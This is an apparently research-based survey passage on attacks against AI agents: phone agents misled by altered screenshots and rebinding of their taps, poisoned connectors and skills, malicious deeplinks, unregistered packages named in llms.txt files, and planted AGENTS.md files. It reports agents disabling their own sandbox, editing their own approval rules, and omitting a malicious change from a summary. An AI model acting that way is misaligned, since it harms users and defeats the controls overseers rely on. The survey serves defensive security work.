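A case study on AppAgent shows how a malicious app could exploit these weaknesses while the agent performs an ordinary task, sending a WeChat message. The app draws a notice that the user can't see, which leads the model to wait before taking its next screenshot. This gives the app more time to alter the screenshot file. The altered image then gets the agent to type text containing a harmless command, which the PC runs. The attack defeats the assumptions that the user can see what the agent sees, that the saved screenshot is unchanged, and that typed text won't run as a command. As a result, an app confined to the phone's sandbox can run commands on a PC where the attacker had no program.

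Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that an app can do this without privileged permissions. The chain they demonstrated needed permission to draw over other apps and to write to shared storage. The one attack that needs no permission only intercepts text. They give no success rate for the whole chain.

The affected software is open-source and mostly for developers and researchers. The study did not cover iPhones or agents built into phones, such as Samsung's Bixby, which have different privileges. The Hacker News checked the five projects on 17 July 2026 and found that they still contained the vulnerable code. Zidong Zhang, the first author, told the outlet that the maintainers had not replied and that the team knew of no use of the attacks outside controlled tests. An attacker would need a malicious app on the phone, debugging switched on, and an agent in the middle of a task.

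Desktop agents have had similar flaws in how they handle local messages. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's gateway trusted any connection from the same machine. The gateway normally asked the owner to approve a new device, but it approved local connections without asking. It also exempted local connections from its limit on password attempts, so Elad Luz, a researcher at Oasis Security, could try more than 300 passwords a second. That is fast enough to find most passwords that people choose, but not a long random token, which OpenClaw also supported.

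Luz ran the attack from a web page. The gateway treated a page open in the owner's browser the same as a program on the owner's computer. An installed app could presumably have carried out the attack at least as easily, since it wouldn't face a browser's restrictions. Once connected, the attacker could send the agent prompts, install skills and change the rules for approving commands. OpenClaw's developers released a fix in less than 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25.

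Claude Code's extension for code editors didn't require a password. According to Datadog's *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), any website the user visited could connect to the extension's local server, read files and, in some cases, run code. Anthropic fixed this in June 2025 by requiring each connection to present a secret token, which the software stores in a file on the computer. The token keeps out websites, and probably sandboxed apps that cannot open the file. But an ordinary desktop program running under the same account could read it, much as the ToolJack attack copied a login token. Authentication therefore closes this channel only if the operating system prevents other programs from reading the secret.

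### Direct launch

An app can also start the agent and supply the opening prompt. Claude Desktop, for example, registers its own type of link, which lets a website, document or other app open it. These links could include a prompt, which Claude Desktop submitted without waiting for the user to press send. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes how one click could make Claude send the user's earlier conversations to an attacker. The interface collapsed long messages, so the user might see only a harmless first line.

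Claude Desktop used to treat a prompt in a link as if the user had written it. If the user had also installed Anthropic's connector for local files, the prompt could leave an instruction for Claude to follow later. In the demonstration, the user asked for a short program, and Claude added code that connected to an address chosen by the attacker. The user expected Claude to write a file at that point, so they had every reason to approve it. Since version 1.1.2321, Claude Desktop only fills in the text from the link, and the user has to send it.

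Text from a link can do harm before it reaches the model. Claude Code accepted links that filled in a prompt. VPN Central's *Claude Code RCE flaw let malicious deeplinks run commands on developer machines* reports that the program scanned its startup instructions too broadly and could treat part of the prompt as a change to its own settings, which could let a link run commands on the computer. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.118.

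Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, supports links that offer to install a connector. The user has to approve the installation, but this protects them only if they can see what they are agreeing to. Utevsky (2026), in *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability*, found that the dialog did not reliably show the command being approved. The latest version was still vulnerable in July 2026. In tests by the security company Proofpoint, the attack also required a click and the user's approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *'CursorJack' Attack Path Exposes Code Execution Risk in AI Development Environment*.

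Links matter most for sandboxed apps. A program that a sandboxed app starts directly usually inherits the app's restrictions. But if the app opens a link to the agent, the operating system starts the agent with its normal rights. Apps can often open links without special permission because this is such a common action.

An unsandboxed desktop program can start an installed agent with any prompt, as the malicious Nx packages did, so it doesn't need a link. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) describes a Windows program without administrator rights that searches for AI tools to use. The paper mentions this attacker only as motivation, and its tests examined whether malware could recognise a researcher's analysis machine by its lack of AI tools.

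Requiring the user to press send blocks attacks through links, but it is less effective against a program that can start the agent with its own prompt or press the button itself. To stop such a program, the agent would need confirmation from a part of the system that ordinary programs cannot control.

### Connectors and skills

A connector gives the model a written description of each tool it offers, and later the results of using it. The connector's developer controls both. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested malicious text in descriptions, parameter fields and results across 12 agent frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests. In 64.9% of the successes the agent made the tool call that the attacker wanted, in 23.0% it contacted the attacker's server, and in 12.1%, or about 3% of all tests, it demonstrably sent out a secret.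 Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes correctly described the malicious text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

A connector's results can be as dangerous as its descriptions. In an example from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), false text in a tool's output described an attacker's program as part of the company's normal cleanup process. An agent using GPT-5.4 scheduled the program to run and told the user the job was done.

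The connector is also a program itself. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built a tool whose stated purpose was to read a file of information about a computer. The tool did this correctly, but it also fetched a command from elsewhere and ran it. The model received only the information it had requested, so nothing in the exchange could have revealed the command.

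Once a user connects an app to an agent, the app can send the agent text through the connector without further permission. The user could approve a fixed set of tool descriptions, and the agent could refuse any that changed later. But tool results have to vary, and the model has to read them, so it is safer to limit what the agent may do after reading them. The connector's own code also needs a sandbox, because checking text doesn't limit what that code can do.

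Skills make the problem worse because agents are meant to follow their instructions. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent's developers are honest, that its software is intact, and that the attacker controls only the content of a published skill. The user installs the skill, and the agent later loads it when a task seems to match, without further action by the attacker. A compromised app could exploit the same trust if it came with a skill that taught agents how to use it.

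The researchers built a testing tool called TrustProbe and applied it to 11 open-source agents. It first traced 1,566 paths in the agents' code by which text from a skill might reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file. A language model then wrote a plausible skill for each path, with a unique marker in a field the attacker would control. TrustProbe installed the skill, ran the agent in a fresh session, and applied this test to path c:

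confirmed(c) ⟺ reached(c) ∧ tainted(c) ∧ framed(c)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all three conditions had to hold: the sensitive operation ran, the marker appeared in the data given to it, and the program's record of function calls matched the traced path. When a skill failed, a model revised it and TrustProbe tried again, for up to eight rounds or 15 minutes per group of paths. The researchers separately checked for a visible effect, such as an altered test file or a request to a server they controlled.

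The researchers confirmed 104 vulnerabilities, at least one in every agent. Of these, 49 let a skill run commands, 27 disclosed files, 22 modified files, five sent network requests to an address the attacker chose, and one ran code inside the agent. OpenClaw had the most, with 24. These numbers count paths through the code, so they don't show which agents are most dangerous. All the agents used the same model, deepseek-v4-flash, almost all ran without a sandbox, and the main tests used the most permissive settings. A more cautious model might have stopped some of the attacks.

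The researchers then switched to the strictest approval settings that would work without a person present. Eight agents, with 89 of the vulnerabilities between them, had such settings. Attacks still succeeded on 31 of those vulnerabilities. In nine cases the agent had a rule against the action but never checked it, and in the other 22 the rules did not cover the action. OpenClaw's approval settings, for instance, applied to commands but not to its tools for reading and writing files. No attack succeeded against OpenCode, Cline or Mistral Vibe under the strict settings. Of the 58 attacks that failed, the researchers could confirm from the logs that the controls had blocked 40. The other 18 did not succeed again, possibly by chance.

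The way an agent presents a skill to its model seems to make the model more likely to follow it. When the researchers pasted the same instructions into an ordinary prompt, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. OpenClaw tells its model to check the list of installed skills and follow any that match, and only one of the 24 attacks on OpenClaw worked as a plain prompt. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the skills were included only if they had already succeeded, while the prompts had to succeed in new runs. Models don't act the same way every time, so some of the skills might also have failed in a second run.

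Wang and colleagues also tested 633 real skills from public collections. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%), content from the skill reached a sensitive operation by one of the vulnerable paths. A useful skill may need to run a command, so this doesn't show that the skills were malicious, but an attacker who took over such a skill might have to change very little. The researchers edited copies of 15 skills, mostly by replacing web addresses with their own, and ten of the copies differed from the originals by no more than two lines. All 15 attacks worked. In some, the agent downloaded an installer from the researchers' server, and in one it downloaded and ran a script. The researchers had chosen skills with addresses that were easy to replace, so the success rate is weak evidence about skills in general.

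None of the 11 agents studied could distinguish a command suggested by a skill from one suggested by the user. Three considered a skill's origin when deciding on approval, but they used it to approve more actions automatically. OpenClaw has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without the user's approval. The proposed remedy is for agents to track which instructions came from a skill until they act on them, require each skill to declare in advance what it needs to do, and check every sensitive operation at a point that cannot be bypassed.

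## How can an application get an agent to install software?

An app that can influence an agent still has to get it to install software, and the attack depends on how the agent does that. Phone agents tap a button, much as their users do, while coding agents usually run a command that downloads a program by name.

The best evidence about phones comes from *Mind the Gap*, in which Qian and colleagues used an Android app without dangerous permissions to redirect an agent's tap into another app. Their app waits until the agent has observed the screen and then changes what is there, without relying on any hostile instructions.

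### How a tap lands in the wrong app

The screen can change while a phone agent waits for its model to choose an action. In the paper's simplest example, which involves no attacker, a phone call comes in just before the agent taps "send" on a message, and the tap answers the call instead.

Qian and colleagues call the deliberate version action rebinding. In their example, a user asks the agent to write a note in a notes app. The agent looks at the app and chooses the button for a new note. While the model is still working, the notes app opens a shopping app whose purchase button is in the same position. The agent taps the spot it chose earlier and buys something. An attack that installs software would use an install button in that position instead.

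If the agent captures the screen at time T_o and acts at time T_a, the gap between observing and acting is

W = T_a − T_o

and the attack works only if the switch to the other app happens at a time T_s such that

T_o < T_s < T_a

The agent's design assumes that the screen at T_a is still the screen at T_o, an assumption the paper calls visual atomicity. This is an old type of flaw called time-of-check to time-of-use, in which a program checks something and later uses it as if nothing could have changed in between. AHA! found the same type of flaw in Claude Desktop, which didn't recheck a disk file before using it.

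Ordinary features of Android make the attack practical. The app on screen can open another app without special permission, as when someone follows a link from a message to a map. Agents tap by screen position because many apps don't label their buttons consistently, and a position works in any app. Android delivers the tap to whatever is at that position and doesn't record which app the agent intended. Apps also keep their place when they go into the background, so an attacker can leave a process half finished and return to it later.

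### Why sound reasoning doesn't prevent the harm

The user wanted a new note, and the model chose the button that creates one, which was correct for the screen it received. The input contained no hostile text for a filter to detect and no harmful request for the model to refuse.

The agent is still a confused deputy, because it uses a permission that the app lacks. But here it is mistaken about where its action will take effect, whereas in prompt injection it is mistaken about whose instruction to follow. Tracking which app supplied each piece of text is a promising defence against malicious skills and hidden text, but it would not stop a redirected tap, because the instruction came from the user.

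Some apparent safeguards can make these attacks easier. Qian and colleagues found that agents restricted to certain apps were easier to exploit over several steps. Such an agent treated the unexpected app as an error and took the most direct route back to the attacker's app, which could then redirect another tap. They give no success rates for this comparison, and their restriction seems to have guided the agent's planning rather than blocked its taps. A rule enforced at the moment of the tap could have a different effect, because it could block taps in any unlisted app. Making the agent reason for longer doesn't help either, since it gives the attacker more time.

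### What the six agents did

The researchers added their attack to an open-source notes app and kept its normal functions, so it is a good model of a legitimate app that an attacker has taken over. They tested the attack on six open-source Android agents with 15 tasks, including installing an app, sending a text message, sharing a photo and buying something online. Eight tasks needed one redirected tap, and the other seven needed several.

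All six agents installed an app. Across all the tasks, the attack succeeded in 80 of the 90 combinations of agent and task. It failed in eight, and the agent did not support the task in the other two.

| Agent | Tasks completed, out of 15 | Average gap in seconds, by task | Unrelated confirmations accepted, out of 10 | Seemingly relevant confirmations accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 15 | 10.96 to 15.43 | 0 | 3 |
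| Droidrun | 15 | 10.95 to 11.98 | 0 | 8 |
| mobile-use | 14 | 9.90 to 11.19 | 1 | 4 |
| AppAgent | 10 | Not reported | 0 | 3 |
| mobiagent | 13 | 5.50 to 5.58 | 0 | 6 |
| AutoGLM | 13 | 4.18 to 5.18 | 0 | 10 |

The researchers measured the gap for five of the agents, with ten trials on each of three tasks. The averages ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, plenty of time for one app to open another. Each agent's gap also varied little, so an attacker could time the switch without watching the agent work. Faster models would shorten the gap, but they would have to be many times faster to make the attack difficult.

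Installation needed only one redirected tap and no further confirmation. The paper reports a 100% success rate for single taps, but that figure covers only the redirected tap itself, not any steps that may have to follow. Its list of single-tap tasks includes uninstalling an app, which also brings up a confirmation, and AutoGLM failed at that. The results for the 15 tasks record only whether each agent succeeded, not how often.

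The task list doesn't specify which app the agents installed or where it came from. If the install button belonged to an app store, the attacker could install only what the store offered, and the new app would begin in its own sandbox with few permissions. It might then gain more, because in separate tests all six agents also approved a request for access to the photo album and another for permission to send notifications. Android deliberately makes accessibility services awkward to switch on, but once the researchers' app opened the relevant settings page, agents often completed the remaining steps without further redirection, apparently because they assumed the app wouldn't work without the service.

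Longer attacks depend on the agent returning to the attacker's app. In ten trials with a series of eight decoy screens, five agents made the expected tap between 87.5% and 100% of the time. Three of them always returned to the app, but mobile-use and AutoGLM did so only 45.7% of the time. If each step were independent, a chain of three taps and two returns would succeed about 15% of the time at AutoGLM's rates. The researchers say that a notification from the app could bring such agents back more reliably, but they don't report a rate. AppAgent could not respond to a notification because it selects from a list of on-screen elements that leaves notifications out, and it failed at five of the longer tasks.

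### Confirmation screens

A confirmation screen makes the attack harder because the agent has to look again before it can continue. This gives the model a chance to detect that something is wrong, which it doesn't have when a single tap is enough.

Qian and colleagues tested this with a screen that asked the agent to confirm the deletion of files. The agents accepted 1 of 60 confirmations when an unrelated screen came first, and 34 of 60 when the preceding screen made the confirmation seem relevant. Each of the six agents had ten trials in each condition. Only AutoGLM went from 0% to 100%, the increase described in the paper's introduction. Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppAgent each accepted only three of ten confirmations in the second condition.

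Judging by these numbers, the models were fairly good at noticing an action that made no sense in context, but much worse when the context had been arranged to explain it. The numbers are also a better guide than the 100% figure to any installation that requires a second step. The experiment left the confirmations to the agent and did not test the separate defence of asking the phone's owner to approve the action.

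### Why malware scanners found nothing

The researchers submitted their app to four analysis services. None of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged it. Hybrid Analysis rated it clean but flagged its ability to open the text-messaging app as suspicious. MobSF, a tool for analysing mobile apps, rated that ability as a low risk and the app's notification permission as dangerous. Plenty of harmless apps have both features, so neither warning would help much in identifying this one.

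Because the agent carries out the harmful step, the app's code only has to display a screen and open another app, which is normal on Android. Running the notes app on a test phone would probably reveal little more unless an agent were operating the phone.

A security program could detect the attack by checking whether the same app was in front when the agent looked at the screen and when it tapped. The scanners in the test had no access to this information.

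### How far the phone results extend

The attacker has to know where the target button will be. The researchers worked this out beforehand on a similar device, and their results depended on the layout. On the Pixel phone they used for most tests, a notification covered the button for deleting files, so both mobiagent and AutoGLM failed at that task. For the longer attacks, they also chose target apps known to keep their state in the background. An attacker targeting the general public would face many screen sizes and app versions, so some attempts would presumably miss.

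The attack also works only if the user asks the agent to do something in the compromised app and isn't watching closely enough to intervene. Qian and colleagues suggest ways an app might infer that an agent rather than a person is using the phone, but they do not report testing them.

The findings are also limited by the models tested. The agents that allowed a choice of model used qwen3-vl-plus, and AutoGLM used a nine-billion-parameter model built for phones. A more capable model might well reject more of the misleading confirmations. It wouldn't necessarily do better against a single redirected tap, because that attack doesn't require the model to make a mistake. For the same reason, the installation result seems likely to apply to other agents that tap by position without checking the screen again. It is weaker evidence about agents built into a phone by its manufacturer, which may have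 other ways of controlling apps.

### Installing software from the command line

Coding agents install software with a package manager, a program that downloads packages by name from a public registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Installing packages is a routine part of programming, and users often let agents do it without asking for approval. An installed package can run its own code with the permissions of whoever installed it, so an attacker only needs to get the agent to install or start malicious software.

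*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrates how an error message can lead an agent to run an attacker's command. The work was done for Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which looks for security flaws in AI systems. A developer asks Claude Code to get a project from a public code repository running. The agent follows the setup notes and installs what they list. When it tries to use the project, it gets an error message that the project must be initialised first, so it runs the step the message recommends. A setup script then fetches a value from an internet record that the attacker controls and runs it as a command. This gives the attacker a live connection to the computer with all the developer's rights, including access to any passwords and keys stored there. The developer sees a message that the setup has finished.

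Reading a project's files is not enough to find out what it will do. The harmful command wasn't in any of them. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* explains that this hid the command from human reviewers, code-analysis software and the agent. The attacker could also replace the command at any time without changing the repository, so even a careful review could soon have been out of date.

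0DIN classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection. It is a borderline case under the definition that Siu and colleagues use, because initialising the project appeared to be exactly what the user wanted, even though it started a malicious program. As Hall and Engelbrecht write, Claude Code "decided to fix an error". A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have run the same script, but might have stopped to read it first.

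The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Hall and Engelbrecht don't say how many attempts they made, which model they used or what the approval settings were. Their main recommendation is that agents should show users everything a setup command will run, including anything it fetches from elsewhere. But the attacker might change the fetched command after the user has seen it, which would be another form of the problem from *Mind the Gap*. To prevent this, the agent would have to keep the copy it displayed and run only that.

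0DIN's attacker started with nothing on the developer's computer. The developer chose the repository, and the agent brought the attacker's code onto the machine. A compromised app is already on the computer, but it could exploit the same tendency of the agent to fix errors. When the agent uses the app, the app can report an error and suggest a fix that installs software. This would matter most for an app in a sandbox.

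### When the documentation is honest but out of date

An attacker may be able to get an agent to install malicious software without writing anything for it to read. In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli startup (Pandex, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*) reported that companies' own documentation was leading agents to package names that nobody had registered. Anyone could register one of those names and choose what the agents would download.

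The researchers looked at llms.txt files, which the web archive Common Crawl describes as a small map of a website for language models. On software companies' sites, these files often include installation instructions. According to a press report quoted in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), the team scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 of the files, counting a longer version that many sites also publish. On 120 sites, about 2% of the domains, a file referred to at least one unregistered package or web domain. The Bosnian news site Mondo reports 227 such references in total, while Tom's Hardware gives slightly higher counts for both files and references.

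Most of the causes are mundane. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists copying errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation in which a language model made up a name. People rarely read these files, so mistakes can remain for a long time.

To find out whether agents would act on the mistakes, the researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware, and one from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour. A few dozen more followed. Each package also recorded the chain of programs that had started it, and these records showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, were involved. The press accounts don't give the share of installations that came from agents, and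 some may have come from people who followed the same instructions.

The researchers also tested models directly by asking them to build a project using a vendor's documentation and tools. The request did not mention the llms.txt file or contain a prompt injection. Tom's Hardware reports that GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the package at least 90% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort. The article links the higher rates to greater autonomy, but other differences between the models may also explain them, and the article doesn't give the number of trials.

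In at least one case, an unknown party had already registered the name of a package missing from npm and uploaded malware under it. Хакер's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) reports that a file published by Clerk, a company that provides login systems for other people's software, included a command that referred to that package. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers contacted it. Clerk said agents were safe if they had installed a particular Clerk plugin, which contained a genuine program of the same name. Agents without the plugin could have downloaded the malware, but according to Mondo, it isn't known whether any did.

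The Clerk case resembles Hardy's compiler. The command identified a program only by name, and the name could refer to Clerk's program or a stranger's, depending on what was already on the machine. The agent treated a name in the vendor's documentation as belonging to the vendor. Security software was unlikely to flag the installation because, as Хакер points out, it would have recorded a trusted agent using a standard package manager to fetch a package from a well-known registry.

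Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes this from prompt injection. In an interview that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, he explains that the instruction can be a harmless one from a legitimate company that becomes dangerous only when someone else claims the abandoned name. A search for hostile text would therefore miss it. Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds* reports that an analysis of more than 500,000 llms.txt files found only four genuine prompt injections, all planted to make a point. The analysis used a strict test, so it may have missed subtler ones.

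The number of exposed agents is hard to estimate. Search Engine Journal also cites data from Ahrefs, a web traffic analysis company, in which 97% of llms.txt files received no requests. Most of these files are therefore probably irrelevant to this attack. But an agent that is building something with a company's software has a good reason to read that company's documentation, and the contacts from corporate networks show that some agents do.

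TechRadar suggests that companies should clean up their documentation and that agents should stop treating documentation as instructions to execute. The second suggestion is hard to follow when a coding agent is asked to set up a vendor's software, because that generally means following the vendor's installation guide. A narrower check would be to confirm that the vendor published a package before installing it. The researchers found that agents didn't do this.

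This attack doesn't require a compromised program on the victim's device, but the attacker doesn't choose who installs the package. A compromised app would give the attacker more control, because it could wait for a particular user's agent to request its documentation and then supply a version that names a package the attacker has registered. The agent would download the package from the public registry, so the app wouldn't need to contain malware or contact the attacker's server.

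## How can an agent be led to weaken security controls?

Even without installing anything, an agent can help an attacker by weakening security controls, which block, limit or report harmful actions. Some controls protect the device from any program on it, while others restrict only the agent.

| Control | Protects or restrains | What an attacker gains by weakening it |
|---|---|---|
| App permissions | The device | Lasting access to data or functions for a compromised app |
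| Malware scanner | The device | Room to run known malware undetected |
| Firewall and network settings | The device | A way in from outside, or a view of the device's traffic |
| Update policy | The device | Old flaws that stay open |
| Approval settings | The agent | Actions that nobody has to confirm |
| The agent's sandbox | The agent | Files and network addresses that the agent could not reach |
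| Choice of model server | The agent | Control over the replies that decide what the agent does |

The operating system enforces most device-level controls and often requires administrator rights to change them. The agent's own software usually enforces the rest, using settings it reads from files. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a toolkit for examining what coding agents leave on a computer, notes that these files are often accessible within the user's security context. When they are, any program running as the user, including the agent, can open them.

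### Why a changed setting can outlast the attack

Unlike a harmful command, which does its damage once, a weakened security control stays weak after the user closes the session, deletes the hostile text and uninstalls the app that supplied it. In the next session, the agent will still act under the attacker's rules, even if the user's request is honest and the session contains nothing suspicious.

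A saved approval can also weaken security controls. Many coding agents let the user approve a whole class of commands so that the agent stops asking about each one. In *From Approval to Abuse*, Yang and Zhang (2026) planted text in a code repository that led agents doing routine work to request much broader approvals than the task required, each with a plausible reason. Once the approval was in place, the attack reached its goal without another prompt in 47 of 58 eligible cases (81.0%). This figure assumes the user granted the approval, so it doesn't show how often people would do so.

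### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, found an instruction file on a customer's computer that made an agent change its own settings. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by the company on 22 October 2026, describes how the company's software stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The agent was following a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers put files with this name in their projects to give agents standing instructions, such as how to run the tests.

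Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes a 13 KB file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Its length and dull tone seem to have made agents more likely to comply, because they refused a short request to install the package. OpenAI's Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but it treats Downloads as trusted once the user has worked there.

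Forever researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet ran the customer's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine. They opened Codex in the folder and gave it an unrelated task. Codex changed its own settings and installed the package before starting the task. In repeated tests, it ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once.

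The settings that Codex changed apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would start the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. According to VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), deleting the planted file would not help because the changed settings stay in place.

Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file for it, which presented a small settings change as routine company configuration. The change sent Claude Code's requests to a server the researchers controlled instead of to Anthropic. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such changes and often refuses suspicious ones, but it made this one in about 50% of tests. Help Net Security does not report how many tests the researchers ran or who, if anyone, approved the change.

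Each request to the researchers' server carried the user's login token, which they used to take over the account without running any code on the computer. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, their server could also pose as the model and tell the agent to run commands outside its sandbox. In about a fifth of tests, they ran code within the same session by having Claude Code start a helper agent that connected to their server immediately.

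An attacker who controls the model server does not need prompt injection, because the agent treats whatever the server returns as the model's decision. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tested four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, against a malicious server placed between the agent and its model. None of them blocked the attack in any configuration tested, including restrictive modes and modes with automated review. Claude Code's planning mode, for example, relied on instructing the model not to make changes, which offered no protection once the attacker was writing the model's replies.

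Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. Forever demonstrated that a web page can save a file with that name to Downloads, but did not establish that this happened to the customer. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026), security engineer Marc David adds that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking but show a notification, while Brave asked for approval when the news site BleepingComputer tried it. David also reports that the campaign behind function-color delivers Windows malware, whereas the planted file relied on a macOS tool. It is therefore unclear how much harm the package would have done if Forever's software had not stopped it.

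The attack requires someone to open an agent in a folder full of files from the internet, so Forever slightly overstates the case when it tells security managers that the attack works without anyone making a mistake. Opening an agent in such a folder may be common. About half of Forever's customers do it at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 Claude Code launches from Downloads on their machines. These are Forever's own figures, which David could not check, and companies that pay to have their agents monitored may well use agents more than most.

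A compromised app could place the same file without a browser. This would mainly help a sandboxed app that can write to Downloads but can't change the agent's settings, since the agent would make the change for it.

### When an agent can edit its own restraints

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, according to VPNLab.io. Clubic reports that both companies advise users to start agents in a project's own folder and to leave approvals and the sandbox on. Forever argues that the companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

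This is convincing about the instruction file but less so about what the agent did next. Codex could change the settings that determined which programs it started, and Claude Code could change which server supplied its model. Vendors have fixed similar flaws before.

In 2025, GitHub Copilot had a flaw that let attackers turn off its approval prompts. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that Copilot, running in Microsoft's editor VS Code, could create and change project files without the user's approval, including a file that could switch off those prompts. Hostile text in a source file or on a web page could therefore get Copilot to edit that file and then run any command without asking the user. The design treated editing project files as safer than running commands, even though editing this file could remove the approval requirement for commands. Microsoft received a report of the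 flaw on 29 June 2025 and fixed it that August.

The same post warns that developers often run several agents in one folder, so one agent could edit another's configuration. Restricting each agent's access to its own settings would not prevent this. An attacker could trick the most easily fooled agent into loosening the rules for the most powerful one.

Configuration files can also be dangerous without any decision by the model. Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found that a code repository could make Codex load its settings from the project folder. Codex then ran any connector commands listed there as soon as it started, without asking the user. It also didn't detect later changes to the commands, so an attacker could replace a harmless version after the developers had accepted it. OpenAI fixed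 this thirteen days after Check Point's report. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* describes flaws that Check Point found in Claude Code, which have since been fixed. One let a project's settings file run a command when the agent opened the project, and another let an attacker route the developer's session through a different server.

Malware scanners may not recognise these files. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file, disguised as part of a coding challenge, that security engines did not detect for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal.

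An agent may even disable a security control without being told to. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers another test by Forever, in which a web page hid a command for Cursor's agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, which the user could approve by pressing Enter. The sandbox blocked the command at first, so the agent disabled the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the page suggested this. The command then ran with the developer's full rights. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026.

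Cursor's agent could change its own sandbox setting, even though the sandbox was meant to limit the agent whatever the model decided. The sandbox therefore protected the user only while the agent had no reason to get around it. An attacker who knows this can leave out the suspicious instruction to disable the sandbox. It may be enough to ask for something that the sandbox will block and let the agent find a way around it.

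NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the closest example to an attack by a compromised application. NVIDIA's security researchers wrote a malicious library and included it in a simple test project. When the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment, it wrote an instruction file for the agent. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its summary for the developer.

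OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised dependency. That is reasonable for NVIDIA's test, because the library already ran as part of the project and could have delayed the program without the agent. The argument is weaker if the instruction file remains after the developer removes the library, or if the agent can change code that the library couldn't reach.

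### Approving a command and rewriting the rules

If a user lets an app answer an agent's approval prompts, the app may be able to change the agent's rules without showing the model any hostile text. People who leave a coding agent running often want to answer prompts from a phone or have a security plugin answer for them. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that in Claude Code, the answer to a prompt can include a change to the rules as well as a yes or no. This feature exists so that users can choose to "always allow" something.

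According to Claude Code's documentation, an answer cannot override a deny rule, which forbids an action outright. The software checked each decision against the rules but didn't stop an answer from deleting one. In the paper's main example, the user has forbidden the agent to read a file of passwords and keys. A remote approval service, which has no access to the user's files, approves an unrelated command and attaches a change that deletes the rule. The agent can then read the file in that session and in later ones, even after the service is gone.

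The researchers ran this attack six times through each of several kinds of plugin, relay and service, and it succeeded every time. It also succeeded in all 24 runs in which a live model chose the agent's actions. Approving the command without changing the rules never exposed the file.

The sandbox did not help, because Claude Code builds the sandbox's limits from the same rules. Fei and colleagues compared the rule change with three altered commands that an approval service might send back instead. In the strict sandbox, the rule change exposed the file in all six runs, and none of the commands did. This is unusually direct evidence that weakening a control can achieve more than a harmful action.

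Claude Code doesn't record who wrote each rule. A deletion by the service leaves the same trace as an edit by the user, so an investigator would have trouble finding the cause. Uninstalling a malicious plugin would not restore the deleted rule.

The researchers read the code of 70 tools and found five that would pass on changes to an agent's rules. One was Anthropic's own Remote Control, which lets the Claude website and phone app answer prompts for a session on a computer. A compromised companion app of this kind could loosen an agent's rules on a computer where the attacker has no program. Only two of the 2,227 plugins in the Claude Code marketplace sent rule changes, and both chose from options that Claude Code had offered.

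Fei and colleagues give a general condition for safety. Let R_0 be the user's original rules, R_t the rules after t changes, and M(R) the set of actions that at least one check refuses under rules R. The user's restrictions survive only if

M(R_t) ⊇ M(R_0)

for every set of rules that the changes could produce. The symbol ⊇ means "contains everything in", so the agent must still refuse everything that it refused at the start. Software that keeps no record of who wrote each rule can accept only changes that leave every current refusal in place. If it does keep such a record, it can also let each party withdraw the restrictions that it alone added.

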